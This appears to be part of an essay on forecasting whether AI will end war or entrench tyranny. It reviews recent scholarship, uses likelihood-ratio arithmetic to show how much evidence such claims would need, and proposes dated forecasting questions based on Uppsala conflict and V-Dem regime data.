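Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They argue that people and organizations, more than the technology, will determine how fast society changes. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but the drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. They want to reform existing institutions, and they criticize both people who assume that superintelligence will remove such obstacles and people who want to keep every institution as it is.

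They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended tasks. Negotiating a peace agreement is much more like an open-ended task than like proving a theorem, because a computer can check a proof but nobody can check in advance that an agreement will survive a change of government.

The argument that institutions change slowly is about AI in general, not war, and it fits some predictions better than others. A renaissance of democracy would need courts, parties and officials who accept losing an election, all of which take years to build. Repression needs fewer people to agree. Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition within three months of local unrest, and Ukraine and Russia, under pressure of war, changed how their armies fought in about two years. Slow institutions are therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will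 soon bring peace or freedom, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will soon help armies and police.

### Disagreements about history

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes over whether AI will transform society are largely about history. They divide participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", each with a strong and a weak version. Strong transformationalists think transformation is certain, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics make a different long-term forecast, and strong skeptics think such forecasts are not worth making.

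They identify three questions that any position has to answer, and think science cannot settle them.

- Is intelligence possible outside biology, and could people recognize it?
- How far ahead is it reasonable to predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, continue steadily, or slow down as new obstacles become harder to overcome?

Both camps have made bad predictions by fitting curves to the past. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such thinking, fitted a different curve to internet use and expected use to level off at around 72 percent. Internet use is now about 92 percent in the United States.

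Fisher and Severini are right that knowing how AI works does not make someone an expert on how societies change. But they understate what evidence can do. A robot policeman has to follow orders and recognize faces, and it would affect a crowd the same way whether or not its intelligence is genuine. Sarma and colleagues also name observations that would help settle the third question, such as the share of AI research done by AI, although they admit the speed of social change is harder to judge in advance.

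Fisher and Severini also argue that people who believe transformative AI is inevitable have a strong reason to get it first, and that their rivals then have the same reason. The belief could therefore help cause a dangerous race even if it is false.

### How much evidence would it take?

The arguments that AI differs from earlier technologies should change the estimates from the record. To calculate by how much, we convert the starting estimate into odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. A 5 percent chance means odds of 1 to 19, so the evidence must be 19 times as probable if the claim is true to raise the estimate to 50 percent.

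| Claim and starting estimate | Ratio needed for 50 percent | Ratio needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| AI will end war: 1 percent | 99 | 891 |
| AI will end war: 5 percent, a generous figure | 19 | 171 |
| AI will make war or tyranny rarer: 30 percent | 2.3 | 21 |

Most of the evidence people offer has a likelihood ratio far below the 19 needed to raise the estimate from 5 to 50 percent. Suppose AI that is better than people at nearly everything is certain to arrive if AI will end war, and has a 50 percent chance of arriving if AI won't. Its arrival would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise the estimate from 5 to 9.5 percent. A plausible argument is even weaker evidence, because Ivan Bloch and Orville Wright had plausible arguments too. It should count for more if it explains why earlier inventions failed and why AI would not fail for the same reason.

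A few peaceful years would not be enough to show that AI was ending war either. By Gleditsch and Pickering's count, states fought no wars against one another from 2004 to 2010, and AI had nothing to do with it. If a lull like that has a one in five chance of happening anyway, its likelihood ratio is at most 5, which would raise a 5 percent probability that AI was ending war to no more than 21 percent.

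Actions that require rival governments to give something up would be better evidence. For example, the United States and China might let each other inspect their largest datacenters. If the chance of that is 60 percent if AI is going to end war and 10 percent if it is not, the ratio is 6 and the estimate rises to 24 percent. If they then kept the agreement through a crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis, and that was four times as likely if the claim is true, the estimate would rise to 56 percent. These figures are guesses. The ratios can also be multiplied only when each piece of evidence adds something new, so five essays that make the same argument count as little more than one.

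A calendar year without any state-based conflict would be even stronger evidence. Uppsala has recorded at least one such conflict in each of the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, so Laplace's formula puts the chance of a year with none at 1 in 82 if nothing has changed. But by then the prediction would already be coming true, and any evidence strong enough to make the end of war likely will probably consist mostly of signs that war is already ending.

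Earlier predictions of permanent tyranny failed too, so the prediction that AI will make autocracy permanent should also start with a low probability, say 5 percent. The argument about automated soldiers is better than most, because they would remove a known reason why dictators fall. If that argument multiplies the odds by 4, the probability rises to 17 percent. Permanent autocracy would still be unlikely, but 17 percent is a high risk for something that might be impossible to undo.

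### Ending war and changing war

The record supports the claim that AI will not end war, but not the claim that it will do little to change war or government. Admirers of the airplane promised too much, but someone who concluded from this in 1910 that airplanes would not matter would have been badly wrong. Even on the narrow question of whether war or tyranny became rarer, the technology had a noticeable effect, in one direction or the other, in half of the fourteen countable claims.

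One can consistently think that AI will almost certainly not abolish war and that it will change war more than any invention since the atomic bomb. Even if the promise of ending war is unrealistic, it may therefore be unsafe for governments to ignore AI.

### Questions with dates

The conflict and regime data make it easy to give predictions about AI the deadlines that most of them lack.

| Question | Latest figure | Who decides |
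|---|---|---|
| Will any calendar year up to 2040 have no state-based conflict? | 65 conflicts in 2025 | Uppsala |
| Will there be fewer than 25 state-based conflicts in 2035? | 65 in 2025 | Uppsala |
| Will organized violence kill fewer than 100,000 people a year on average from 2031 to 2035? | About 244,600 in 2025 | Uppsala |
| Will two nuclear powers fight a war with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a year between 2027 and 2035? | One borderline case, in 1999 | Uppsala |
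| Will there be fewer than 80 autocracies at the end of 2035, or more than 110? | 92 at the end of 2025 | V-Dem |
| Will fewer than 15 countries start to democratize from 2026 to 2035? | 3 in 2025 | V-Dem |
| Will the United States and China have an AI agreement with inspections in force by the end of 2030? | None | The text of the agreement |

The thresholds have to be far enough from the present figures that the figures would rarely reach them by chance. Uppsala's count was in the thirties around 2010, so a fall to 35 would be weak evidence about AI. If countries keep starting to democratize at the 2025 rate, about 30 will have started by 2035, and that number would typically vary by five or six by chance. Fewer than 15 would be good evidence that autocracies had become harder to open, though not necessarily because of AI.

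Past data can supply a starting estimate for some of these questions. Bailo and Goldsmith's data contain one borderline war in 1,115 pair-years up to 2010, where a pair-year is one pair of nuclear states observed for one year. Today's nine nuclear powers form 36 pairs, which adds 540 pair-years without a war from 2011 to 2025. At a rate of one war per 1,655 pair-years, the chance of at least one war among the 36 pairs in the nine years from 2027 to 2035 is about 18 percent. A forecaster should then adjust this estimate, because most of these pairs have little reason to fight, but India and Pakistan fought as recently as 2025.

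Sarma and colleagues recommend also asking conditional questions, because a government can't tell from a single probability whether acting would change it. Forecasters could estimate the chance of fewer than 25 conflicts in 2035 if the United States and China have an inspection agreement by 2030, and the chance if they don't. If the estimates were 6 percent with the agreement and 3 percent without it, the agreement would look valuable. Part of the gap would arise because governments sign such agreements when relations are already improving, so forecasters should also estimate how much of it the inspections themselves would cause.
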